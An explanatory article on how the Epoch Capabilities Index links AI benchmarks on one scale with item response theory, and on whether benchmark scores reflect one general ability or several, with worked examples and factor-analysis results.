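# Linking AI benchmarks on one capability scale when the benchmarks measure different abilities

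## How are many benchmarks put on one scale?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to many AI models and report the share each model got right. Two models tested on the same benchmark are easy to compare. Over any period longer than a few years, though, most pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years. After that it is *saturated*, meaning the best models all score near the top, and testers switch to a harder benchmark.

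Very hard benchmarks are of little use for comparing older models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100% on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. A benchmark separates models only while their scores are in its middle range, and models now pass through that range quickly.

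Statistical indices get around this by *linking*, or placing results from different benchmarks on one scale, using models tested on more than one of them. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes and updates. It gives each model a single number for a broad capability that is useful across many tasks, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ score. The record in November 2026 was 174, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*; the previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The meaning of this five-point gap depends partly on arithmetic and partly on whether the benchmarks used for the two scores measure the same thing.

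### The formula

The ECI takes its core from item response theory, a family of methods that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, the number that appears in the index. D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale as C, much as a chess puzzle can have an Elo rating on the same scale as players. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, close to 0% when C is far below D, and close to 100% when C is far above D. In between, the score rises roughly linearly with capability.

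The slope α sets how fast a model's expected score on a benchmark rises with its capability. In Epoch AI's worked example, WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model that moves from 145 to 150 on the index should gain about 10 percentage points on WeirdML and about 24 on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark therefore separates models well only when their capability is close to its difficulty, while a shallow one separates them less precisely but over a wider range.

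Nobody observes C, D or α. All three come out of the scores.

### A link worked by hand

Turned round, the formula gives a model's capability from its score:

C = D + (1/α) · ln(score / (1 − score))

The difficulty and slope of one benchmark can be chosen freely, for example 130 and 0.1. This is because the predicted scores stay the same if we add the same amount to every capability and difficulty, or if we double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope. Any scale of this kind therefore needs two conventions, one to set its zero point and one to set the size of its unit.

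Models P and Q take both X and a second benchmark, Y. Model R takes only Y, and model S takes only X.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 27% | 130 |
| Q | 73% | 50% | 140 |
| R | not taken | 73% | 150 |
| S | 82% | not taken | 145 |

On X, P scores 50%, so its capability equals X's difficulty, 130. Q scores 73%, and the natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. Dividing that by X's slope of 0.1 puts Q ten points above P, at 140. On Y, Q scores 50%, so Y's difficulty is 140, ten points above X's. P is ten points below that and scores 27%, which gives a logarithm of about −1, so Y's slope is also 0.1.

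Now R and S are on a common scale. R's 73% on Y puts it at 150, and S's 82% on X puts it at 145, so R is the more capable model despite its lower raw score. The comparison depends on P and Q. They are *bridging models*, which were tested on two benchmarks and so help determine the benchmarks' relative difficulty.

In this toy case, four scores exactly determine four unknowns (the capabilities of P and Q, and the difficulty and slope of Y). Real data are noisier and have more scores than unknowns, so a computer looks for the values that best fit all the scores. Most models also have no score on most benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two models released years apart may share no benchmark, and there may be no third model tested on a benchmark from each side. The comparison then depends on a chain of links like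 the one above.

### The index in late 2026

As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and reported scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag, it uses scores that developers published for their own models. It added these older tests to widen the range of difficulties. Developers may publish only their flattering results, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that an index built on such scores alone could be biased. Results from the other two sources are published whether or not they are flattering.

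Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts the scores so that 0 stands for guessing and 1 for the best possible result. On a four-option multiple-choice test, guessing earns 25%, so a raw 70% becomes 60%. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of the problems in its three lower tiers, so the best possible score on those tiers was 57%, and a raw 40% becomes about 70%. If a model took a benchmark under several settings, such as with more or less time to reason, Epoch AI uses its best score. It leaves out models from before 2023 because there is too little data on them.

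A model also needs four scores to qualify, according to the data page. The December 2026 version of the methodology is stricter and requires at least four adjusted scores between 0.1 and 0.9. The reason is that the S-curve flattens near its ends, so a model that scores 99% on four easy tests could have almost any capability above a certain level. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

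The fit uses each model's average score on each benchmark. Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks nobody has released those. Ho and colleagues point out that if someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, its questions would count about twice as much, even though no model's answers had changed. The weight of a kind of task in the index therefore depends partly on how test makers divide it into benchmarks. Epoch AI guards against one form of double counting by using only the newer score when a model took both versions of a FrontierMath benchmark.

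Epoch AI has used a Bayesian fit since November 2026. A Bayesian fit starts with a range of possible values for each unknown and narrows it using the data. Epoch AI starts with wide, flat ranges for capability and difficulty, and uses no information about release dates, computing power or developers. The fit allows for noise in the scores, with more on some benchmarks than on others. The noise is largest at an expected score of 50% and shrinks toward both ends. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, it is 6 points at 90%. The fit produces a distribution of plausible capabilities for each model. The published ECI is the mean of that distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

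In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparison of models as the reasons for the change. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores changed by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

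Finally, Epoch AI applies the two conventions by shifting and stretching the fitted scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. These two anchor scores are fixed, so they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 24 points above GPT-5, slightly more than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the index was launched, a gain of five ECI points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Because all the scores are fitted together, a model's score can shift slightly when other models' results are added.

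The 2025 paper used the same formula but fitted it by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. It fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. It based its error bars on how far a value could move before the overall fit became 5% worse.

### One number per model

Linking benchmarks this way assumes that one number per model explains its scores on every benchmark, apart from noise. Such scores are called *unidimensional*, meaning that a single ability explains them, where an ability is an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from scores. This is a strong assumption because it implies that a model with a higher C than another has a higher expected score on every benchmark in the set, whether the benchmark tests chess, bug-fixing or recall of facts. It also implies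 that any group of bridging models should yield the same difficulty for Y, apart from chance variation.

Ho and colleagues assumed for simplicity that a single number captures a model's capabilities, though they write that this "is of course not the case". Hardly anyone had tried to combine benchmarks before, and they wanted to see whether the simplest version would be informative. They judged that it was, since the resulting rankings broadly matched what people who use the models would expect, and they invited others to build versions with several abilities. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) is one such version. Epoch AI also warns users that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field.

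To see what can go wrong, suppose two running clubs want a single ranking of all their members. The first club trains sprinters, who race over 100, 200 and 400 metres. The second trains distance runners, who race over 5,000 and 10,000 metres and occasionally 400. Across all the results, people who do well over 100 metres tend to do well over 200, and people who do well over 5,000 tend to do well over 10,000. From these patterns one can infer two abilities, speed and endurance. An ability inferred from the way results rise and fall together is called a *factor*. How strongly a result depends on a factor is its *loading* on that factor. For example, the 100 metres has a high loading on speed and a low one on endurance.

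The 400 metres is the only race that both clubs run, so every comparison between them depends on it. The equivalent in AI testing is a *bridging benchmark*, a benchmark taken by two groups of models that otherwise share few or none. The 400 metres mostly tests speed, so the distance runners do badly in it and are placed low on the common scale. A good time over 5,000 metres then counts for little, because runners placed low on the scale often achieve one. If the ranking is meant to measure general running ability, it places the distance runners too low. Repeating the 400 metres would not help, because the error does not come from chance. This is *linking bias*, a systematic error in a model's place on the intended scale caused by the mix of abilities that the link tests. If the shared race had been 3,000 metres, the error would have favoured the distance runners.

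The same thing can happen in the small link above. Suppose that X tests factual knowledge and Y tests coding, and that P and Q come from a developer that trains its models heavily on code. Their scores on X stay the same, but their scores on Y rise from 27% and 50% to 38% and 62%. The arithmetic then gives Y a difficulty of 135 instead of 140. R's 73% on Y now converts to 145, level with S, so R loses its five-point lead even though neither R nor S has changed a single answer. The four scores of P and Q fit the formula perfectly in both versions, so they can't show whether Y is an easy coding benchmark or P and Q are unusually good at coding.

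## Do AI benchmarks measure one ability or several?

With scores for hundreds of models on a dozen benchmarks, researchers can begin to tell whether high coding scores come from an easy benchmark or from models that are unusually good at coding. If a single ability explains all the scores, doing better than expected on one coding benchmark should not predict doing better than expected on another. If coding is partly a separate ability, the same models will do better than expected on several coding benchmarks but about as expected on tests of knowledge. Several teams have looked for such patterns since 2023. Most found one dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores, but they disagree about what other dimensions there are.

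### How researchers count abilities

The simplest evidence is the correlation between two benchmarks across the models tested on both. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near 1 means that models with high scores on one benchmark also have high scores on the other. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which use only the order of the models, between pairs of 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so benchmarks on the same subject rank models only somewhat more similarly than benchmarks on different subjects. Some of these correlations are based on as few as five models.

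Fifteen benchmarks have 105 pairwise correlations, which *principal component analysis* can summarize. The analyst rescales the scores on each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1, then finds the first component, the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it accounts for, and the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) found a first eigenvalue of 9.53 for twelve benchmarks, so the first component accounted for 9.53/12, or 79.4%, of the variance.

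*Factor analysis* starts from an assumption about how the scores arise. For a model's rescaled score z on benchmark j, it assumes

z_j = λ_j1·f_1 + λ_j2·f_2 + … + e_j

Here each f is one of the model's abilities, each λ is a loading, and e_j is whatever is specific to benchmark j, including noise. A principal component mixes the specific part with the shared part, while factor analysis separates them, so the two methods give different percentages for the same scores. A factor on which all the benchmarks load positively is called a *general factor*, whatever it represents.

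Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so researchers need a rule for how many components to count as factors. The usual rule is *parallel analysis*, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of models and benchmarks, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of the random tables' eigenvalues of the same rank. For Zhu's table of 96 rows and twelve benchmarks, the threshold was 1.79 for the first factor and 1.57 for the second. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, so by this rule there is one factor.

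Parallel analysis protects against false factors but can miss real ones that are closely related, so finding a single factor doesn't rule out several abilities. For example, twelve imaginary benchmarks, six for coding and six for knowledge, might have a correlation of 0.85 between any two of the same kind and 0.70 between any two of different kinds. By construction, they measure two abilities, which have a correlation of about 0.82. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 5(0.85) + 6(0.70) = 9.45, or 79% of the total. The second, which contrasts coding with knowledge, is 1 + 5(0.85) − 6(0.70) = 1.05. With 96 models, this is well below the threshold of 1.57, so the analyst would usually report a single factor.

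The *bifactor model* suits this situation better. It gives every question two loadings, one on a general factor and one on a factor specific to its group, usually its benchmark. The specific factors are uncorrelated with the general one, so they capture only what the questions in a group share beyond general capability.

### One large factor and some small ones

Early studies reached conflicting conclusions about how many factors underlie benchmark scores. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on twelve tests and found a dominant general factor, with a mean correlation of 0.73 between tests. Zhu's review of this work also includes Maimon and colleagues, who found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using a looser rule for keeping factors.

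The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers who rate AI tasks by the abilities they demand, attributes such conflicts mainly to changing populations of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too little. Factor analysis relies on differences between models, so an ability that every model in a generation has, or that none has, cannot appear as a factor. *BenchScope* (2026) concludes that the number of dimensions depends on both the benchmark and the population of models, and that researchers should recalculate it as the models change.

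Later studies mostly agree about the first factor but differ on whether there are others. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explains 75% of the variance. Parallel analysis did not support a second factor. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, though up to three components pass the comparison with random data. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests how many dimensions best predict hidden scores in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, and finds that two do. The first ranks models by overall capability, and the second divides the benchmarks by domain.

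These methods do not find a dominant factor in every set of AI benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 134 models and eight safety benchmarks. One factor explains only 47% of the variance, and the best-fitting solution has three factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlate at 0.89 with each other. Each correlates at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Strict models do well on the first two and badly on the third, a sharper trade-off than any among the capability benchmarks.

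The benchmark scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index have a small second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, 2025) applies principal component analysis to these scores. The first component holds about half the variance, with positive weights on all the benchmarks and no single one dominating. The second is borderline by parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are on agentic tests, in which a model works through a many-step task with software tools: The Agent Company (0.42), OSUniverse (0.37), OSWorld (0.35) and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33). It has negative weights on two vision tests, VideoMME (−0.35) and VPCT (−0.28), and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

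The component is called "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five with the lowest values were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. A high value means only that a model was better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than its overall level would suggest. It doesn't mean that the model was poor at mathematics in absolute terms, because any component uncorrelated with an all-positive first component must have weights of both signs. Burnham thinks Anthropic made Claude this way on purpose, since the company had concentrated on agentic coding. If so, a developer's priorities can raise one group of scores without raising the rest equally, as with models P and Q in the worked link above.

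A similar division appears in Zhu's data, which lends some support to a result that was only borderline significant in one data set. Zhu used a different source, the leaderboard of the testing company Artificial Analysis as of 6 July 2026, where 96 configurations (each a model under one reasoning setting) had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu adjusted for release date and forced a three-factor solution. The first factor was agentic, with loadings of 1.01 for Terminal-Bench 2.1, in which models complete tasks at a computer's command line, and 0.84 for GDPval, a test of professional work. The second was academic knowledge, with a loading of 0.95 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The third was mostly CritPt, a physics benchmark, with a loading of 0.99. No rule for counting factors favoured exactly three, and two of the correlations between the factors were around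 0.7, so the factors are at most subdivisions of one general ability.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for groups in another way, by removing the first component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks and correlating what remained. MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59. GSM8K, which consists of school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval, which asks for short programs, had a correlation of 0.53. Most other pairs turned negative, and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer reads the negative values as trade-offs, such as knowledge against code, but they are mostly a result of the method. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. This alone pushes the average correlation to around −1/4, so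 the two positive pairs are better evidence of groups than the negative ones.

### Does a second factor help to predict scores?

Zhu mainly wanted to know whether four "economic" benchmarks, meant to represent paid work, measure something that the academic ones don't. The four benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. Zhu then tested whether several factors predict unseen scores better than one overall number does.

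Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted each model's score on it from the other eleven in two ways. The first prediction used only the model's average score on those eleven, and the second used its positions on three factors. To keep the comparison fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each time without the hidden benchmark or the models whose scores were being predicted. ΔMSE is the mean squared error of the first prediction minus that of the second, on scores rescaled to variance 1. A positive ΔMSE means the three factors predicted scores more accurately than the average did, which favours several factors over one.

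With ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, the average alone explained 77.1% of the variance in the hidden economic benchmark scores. Using three factors raised this to 80.8%, which cut the remaining error by about a sixth (ΔMSE 0.037, 95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The gain was slightly larger for the eight other benchmarks, at 0.048, so the extra structure appears across the whole set, not just in the economic benchmarks. Using two, four or five factors also predicted the scores better than the average alone.

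The advantage reversed with two decision-tree methods, to −0.23 for random forests and −0.18 for gradient boosting. Tree methods need more data than linear ones, and Zhu had only 96 rows. They also predicted the economic scores less well than ridge regression even when the average was their only input. The reversal is therefore better evidence of how tree methods perform on small samples than of how many abilities the benchmarks measure, but the case for several factors in these data still depends on linear methods.

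The test hid one economic benchmark at a time, so the eleven remaining benchmarks always included the other three. Part of the gain may therefore come from predicting one agentic benchmark from another. Zhu did not try hiding all four at once.

### Six structures compared

Most of these studies have only one score per model on each benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. It fits six possible structures to repeated samples of questions from six benchmarks.

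| Structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated abilities | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor: general factor plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Bifactor with correlated specific factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

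RMSEA measures how far the correlations implied by a structure are from the actual ones, where 0 is a perfect fit. AUC measures how well the fitted structure separates right answers from wrong ones in data held back from the fit, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The structure with six unrelated abilities predicts well but fits the correlations worst, because it doesn't allow for links between benchmarks. The most flexible structure fits the correlations best but predicts poorly, which is typical of overfitting. Hardy and colleagues prefer the plain bifactor model, which does well on both measures. A single general factor comes fairly close to it.

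It is less clear what the specific factors represent. When the team assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the flexible structures still fitted well. Some questions correlate beyond what general capability explains, and their benchmark labels only partly identify the reason.

One reason to take the division between general and specific factors seriously is that they respond to different things. In the same study, the general factor rises steeply with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. The specific factor for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, hardly depends on size but does depend on whether developers had tuned the model to follow instructions. That tuning was associated with lower values on the factor for MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) reports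 a comparable split, using a statistical model with four abilities, each tied in advance to one benchmark. Mathematics is associated mainly with the amount of training data, and common-sense reasoning more with model size.

### What inflates the general factor?

Most of these data sets pool models from several years. Newer models are better at nearly everything, and this alone produces high correlations between benchmarks. Suppose that among models released in the same month, coding scores and knowledge scores each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. If general progress adds 3 to the variance of both when several years of models are pooled, the correlation becomes (0.2 + 3)/(1 + 3) = 0.8, even though it is still 0.2 among models of the same age.

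Epoch AI acknowledges that its own correlations have this problem. Its scores for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Epoch AI says this helps explain some high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, two measures on which current models differ.

To see how much of the general factor is left without this trend, researchers predict each model's benchmark scores from its release date, subtract the predictions, and analyse the remainder. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses the same method with model size instead of release date, on 4,395 models and 19 sets of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles.

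| Study | Removed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, 96 configurations | Release date | First factor's share of shared variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Krakauer, 19 models | Release date | First component's share of all variance | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns, 4,395 models | Model size | Mean correlation between task sets | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The general factor shrinks each time but remains the largest factor in the data. In Krakauer's analysis, all ten correlations stay positive, and their average falls only from 0.82 to 0.71. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. Zhu estimates a fall of 14.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 32.7 points to a rise of 5.3 points.

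The part associated with release date is also real, because later models are more capable. Which figure matters depends on the comparison. A chart of progress since 2023 is meant to show that trend. The adjusted figures are a better guide for choosing between two models released this autumn, because the trend is irrelevant to that choice.

The first factor's share of the variance depends heavily on how the analyst scales the scores. In Kearns, the first factor held 72% of the shared variance in the plain analysis and 41% in the version that includes model size. Kearns takes this drop as evidence that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. But that version also puts the scores through a logit transformation, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range. A third version, with the transformation but without model size, also gives 41%, so the drop comes from the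 transformation. In Zhu's data, a logit transformation raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. A gap of ten or twenty points between two studies may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

Kearns also finds more factors than other studies do. Parallel analysis supported five factors before the adjustment for size and six after it, though the sixth barely passed. With more than 4,000 models, even a very weak factor can pass this test, so the result contradicts Zhu's single factor less than it seems to.

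### Is the general factor getting weaker?

Krakauer argues that a single component explains less of the variation in benchmark scores among newer models. Krakauer groups models into generations by release date and runs a separate principal component analysis on each, using scores on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval. The first component explained 92% of the variation for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers beginning to specialise after they had all followed the same recipe of making models larger.

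The 64% figure is based on only four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent directions, so their scores can't show the full structure of four benchmarks, and Krakauer notes that parallel analysis is impossible here. In another generation, with seven models and four benchmarks, random scores would produce a first component of 64% or more about one time in twenty. With only four models, this would happen more often. A share of 64% is therefore compatible with a strong general factor disturbed by a few odd scores, and also with no relation between the benchmarks.

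The paper's other comparison is somewhat better. With GPQA Diamond added as a fifth benchmark, the share falls from 92% to 77% between the first two of these generations, with seven models in each. In both generations, the test supports one factor but not a second. Models within a generation are close in age, so pooling years cannot explain much of the fall. However, replacing one or two of the seven models could change the result substantially, and Krakauer gives no uncertainty interval for the fall. The decline is a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it requires a larger set of recent models.

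### Variants of one model and missing scores

Leaderboards often list many versions of the same model, and a large share of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified copies of a few original models. Hardy and colleagues warn that these copies make results look more precise than they are and bias the factors toward the largest model families. If one family is unusually good at mathematics, two hundred copies of it can look like two hundred independent pieces of evidence for a mathematics factor. Copies can also strengthen the general factor if they differ mainly in overall quality.

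Keeping only the best configuration of each model in Zhu's data raised the first factor's share of shared variance from 74.5% to 90.2%, so the share was not large because of duplicates. But this removed only seven of the complete table's 96 rows, and the share changed by almost 16 points, so it is not stable. The advantage in prediction barely changed, from 0.037 to 0.038, which makes it the more dependable of Zhu's two results.

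Missing scores are a separate problem, because principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every benchmark, and most of those scores are missing from the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average of the results from the five models whose known scores were most similar. A model needed only eight real scores to be included, so more than half of its scores could be estimates.

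An estimate of this kind is based on how similar models score on the missing benchmark, so it leaves out the model's peculiar strengths and weaknesses, which analysts would need to detect a second factor. Suppose two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.5, and half the models lack a score on the second. If the analyst fills each gap with the best prediction from the first benchmark, the correlation in the completed table rises to about 0.63.

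Filling gaps from similar models might also strengthen a second component. The nearest neighbours of a Claude model are often other Claude models, so one real result on an agentic benchmark can affect the filled-in scores of several Claude models. Burnham does not report the analysis without filled-in scores, so it is hard to say which effect was stronger. A large first component can appear without filled-in scores, since Zhu used only complete rows and found a larger one than Burnham did. But the two studies used different benchmarks and models, so the difference between their results doesn't measure the effect of filling in.

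### Differences among current frontier models

A first component that explains 79% of the variance does so across all the models in a table, from weak to strong. People who consult an index often compare models near the top, where the range is much smaller and the other components account for a larger share of the differences.

In Zhu's prediction test, predictions from a model's average on the other benchmarks missed its scores on economic benchmarks by about 0.47 standard deviations. If two models' misses are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.67. If the models' predicted scores are 2 standard deviations apart, as they might be for models from different generations, the weaker model would score higher on a given economic benchmark about once in 700 comparisons. If they are only 0.2 apart, it would score higher 38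 times in 100. The same general factor explains most of the variance in both cases. Some of the reversals would come from noise in the scores, and some from real differences in what the models are good at.

Hardy and colleagues found something similar when they ranked models by the general factor alone, after adjusting for differences in size, tuning and contributor. The new ranking correlated 0.86 with the leaderboard's. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%, while about 90% stayed in the top 10%. Of the leaderboard's bottom 1%, 64% stayed in the bottom 1%.

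*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) measures the *effective dimensionality* of frontier models' scores on three leaderboards. Effective dimensionality is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when one component holds all the variance, and it equals the number of benchmarks when all components are the same size. The values ranged from 2.86 to 4.80. The same formula gives about 1.6 for Zhu's table, which covers a wider range of models. The comparison is loose because the sets of benchmarks differ, but one would expect higher values when the models in a table are closer together in overall capability.

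Finally, a general factor covers only the abilities tested by the benchmarks in the table. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten recent models a set of tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on eleven standard benchmarks. Ten of those benchmarks are the ones that had given a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. One part of the set, in which models complete visual patterns presented as images, had a correlation of 0.09 with the benchmark average, though this number is rough because there were so few models.

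## What does one number measure when there are several abilities?

The fit behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model one number, whether or not a single ability explains the scores. If several abilities do, the number is roughly a weighted sum of them. The weights depend on how steeply each benchmark's scores rise with each ability and on how the abilities correlate among the models tested, rather than on anyone's choice. Psychometricians, who study how to measure people's abilities, call this sum the *reference composite*. A scale that measures such a sum is a *composite scale*.

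### How the weights arise

With several abilities, the index's formula needs a slope for each. Reckase (1989), in *The Interpretation and Application of Multidimensional Item Response Theory Models*, gives a formula of this kind. For two abilities it is

score = σ(a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + d)

Here f₁ and f₂ are a model's two abilities, say coding and knowledge. a₁ and a₂ are the benchmark's slopes on them, and d is higher for easier benchmarks. A pure coding benchmark has a₂ = 0.

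In 1986 the psychometrician M. Wang proposed that fitting a one-ability formula to scores like these produces a scale that is a weighted average of the abilities, with weights that depend on the questions' slopes. *Curvilinearity in the Reference Composite and Practical Implications for Measurement* (Liao, Bolt and Kim, 2024) gives the example of a mathematics test that measures algebra and geometry, where a single scale averages the two in this way.

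Fang (2008), in *Using a Projection Method to Estimate Subscores from Tests with Multidimensional Structures*, gives the calculation. The analyst writes the slopes in a table A, with one row per question and one column per ability, and multiplies the transposed table by the original to get AᵀA. The weights are the eigenvector of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalue, which is the combination of abilities that the questions as a whole separate best. This version assumes uncorrelated abilities. If the abilities correlate, the analyst first re-expresses the slopes in terms of uncorrelated ones, and the correlations affect the weights through that step. For benchmarks that each measure only one ability, the rule reduces to

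weight of an ability ∝ (sum of its benchmarks' squared slopes) × (its correlation with the composite)

The correlation on the right depends on the weights, so the analyst has to find weights that satisfy the rule for every ability at once.

Suppose that coding and knowledge each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 among the models tested, and that there are four equally steep benchmarks, two for each ability. The composite then weights the two abilities equally, and its correlation with each is √((1 + 0.8)/2) ≈ 0.95.

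With three coding benchmarks and one knowledge benchmark, the weights are 0.801 for coding and 0.237 for knowledge. The composite's correlation with coding is 0.801 + 0.8 × 0.237 = 0.99, and its correlation with knowledge is 0.8 × 0.801 + 0.237 = 0.88. These weights satisfy the rule because the ratio of 3 × 0.99 to 1 × 0.88 is the same as the ratio of 0.801 to 0.237. Coding therefore has about 3.4 times the weight of knowledge, with three times as many benchmarks.

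The lean of a composite scale toward some abilities and away from others is its *tilt*. The same four benchmarks produce very different tilts in populations where the abilities are less closely related:

| Correlation between coding and knowledge | Composite's correlations with coding and knowledge: two benchmarks each | Three coding, one knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.99 and 0.88 |
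| 0.5 | 0.87 and 0.87 | 0.99 and 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 and 0.77 | 1.00 and 0.29 |
| 0 | undetermined | 1 and 0 |

A lopsided choice of benchmarks does fairly little harm when abilities correlate strongly, as they seem to across most sets of capability benchmarks. If the abilities are unrelated, the fitted index gives the single knowledge benchmark no weight, whereas a plain average of the four scores would give it a quarter. A fitted index can therefore be more one-sided than a plain average of the same results.

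Wang's rule is an approximation. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the Linear Composite Conjecture for Unidimensional IRT Scale*, tested it in simulations with two abilities. The fitted scale was close to the predicted composite when the abilities were positively correlated, but was unstable when they were negatively correlated. That is a reason to be wary of a single index of AI safety, because across models, refusing harmful requests is strongly negatively correlated with answering harmless ones that look harmful.

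A weighted sum also assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, which isn't true for some tasks. For example, a model that can't read a screenshot can't fix the error shown in it, however well it codes. Reckase compared the additive formula with one that multiplies the abilities' contributions, so that a serious weakness in either ability limits the score. With 20 simulated questions matched under both formulas, the distributions of total scores were nearly the same, with means of 10.9 and 10.8. The formulas predicted similar scores for people whose two abilities were within one standard deviation of each other, but the additive formula predicted higher scores for people whose abilities differed more. Total scores therefore give little sign of which formula is right, and the choice matters mainly for those who are much stronger in one ability than the other.

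### Why some benchmarks count more than others

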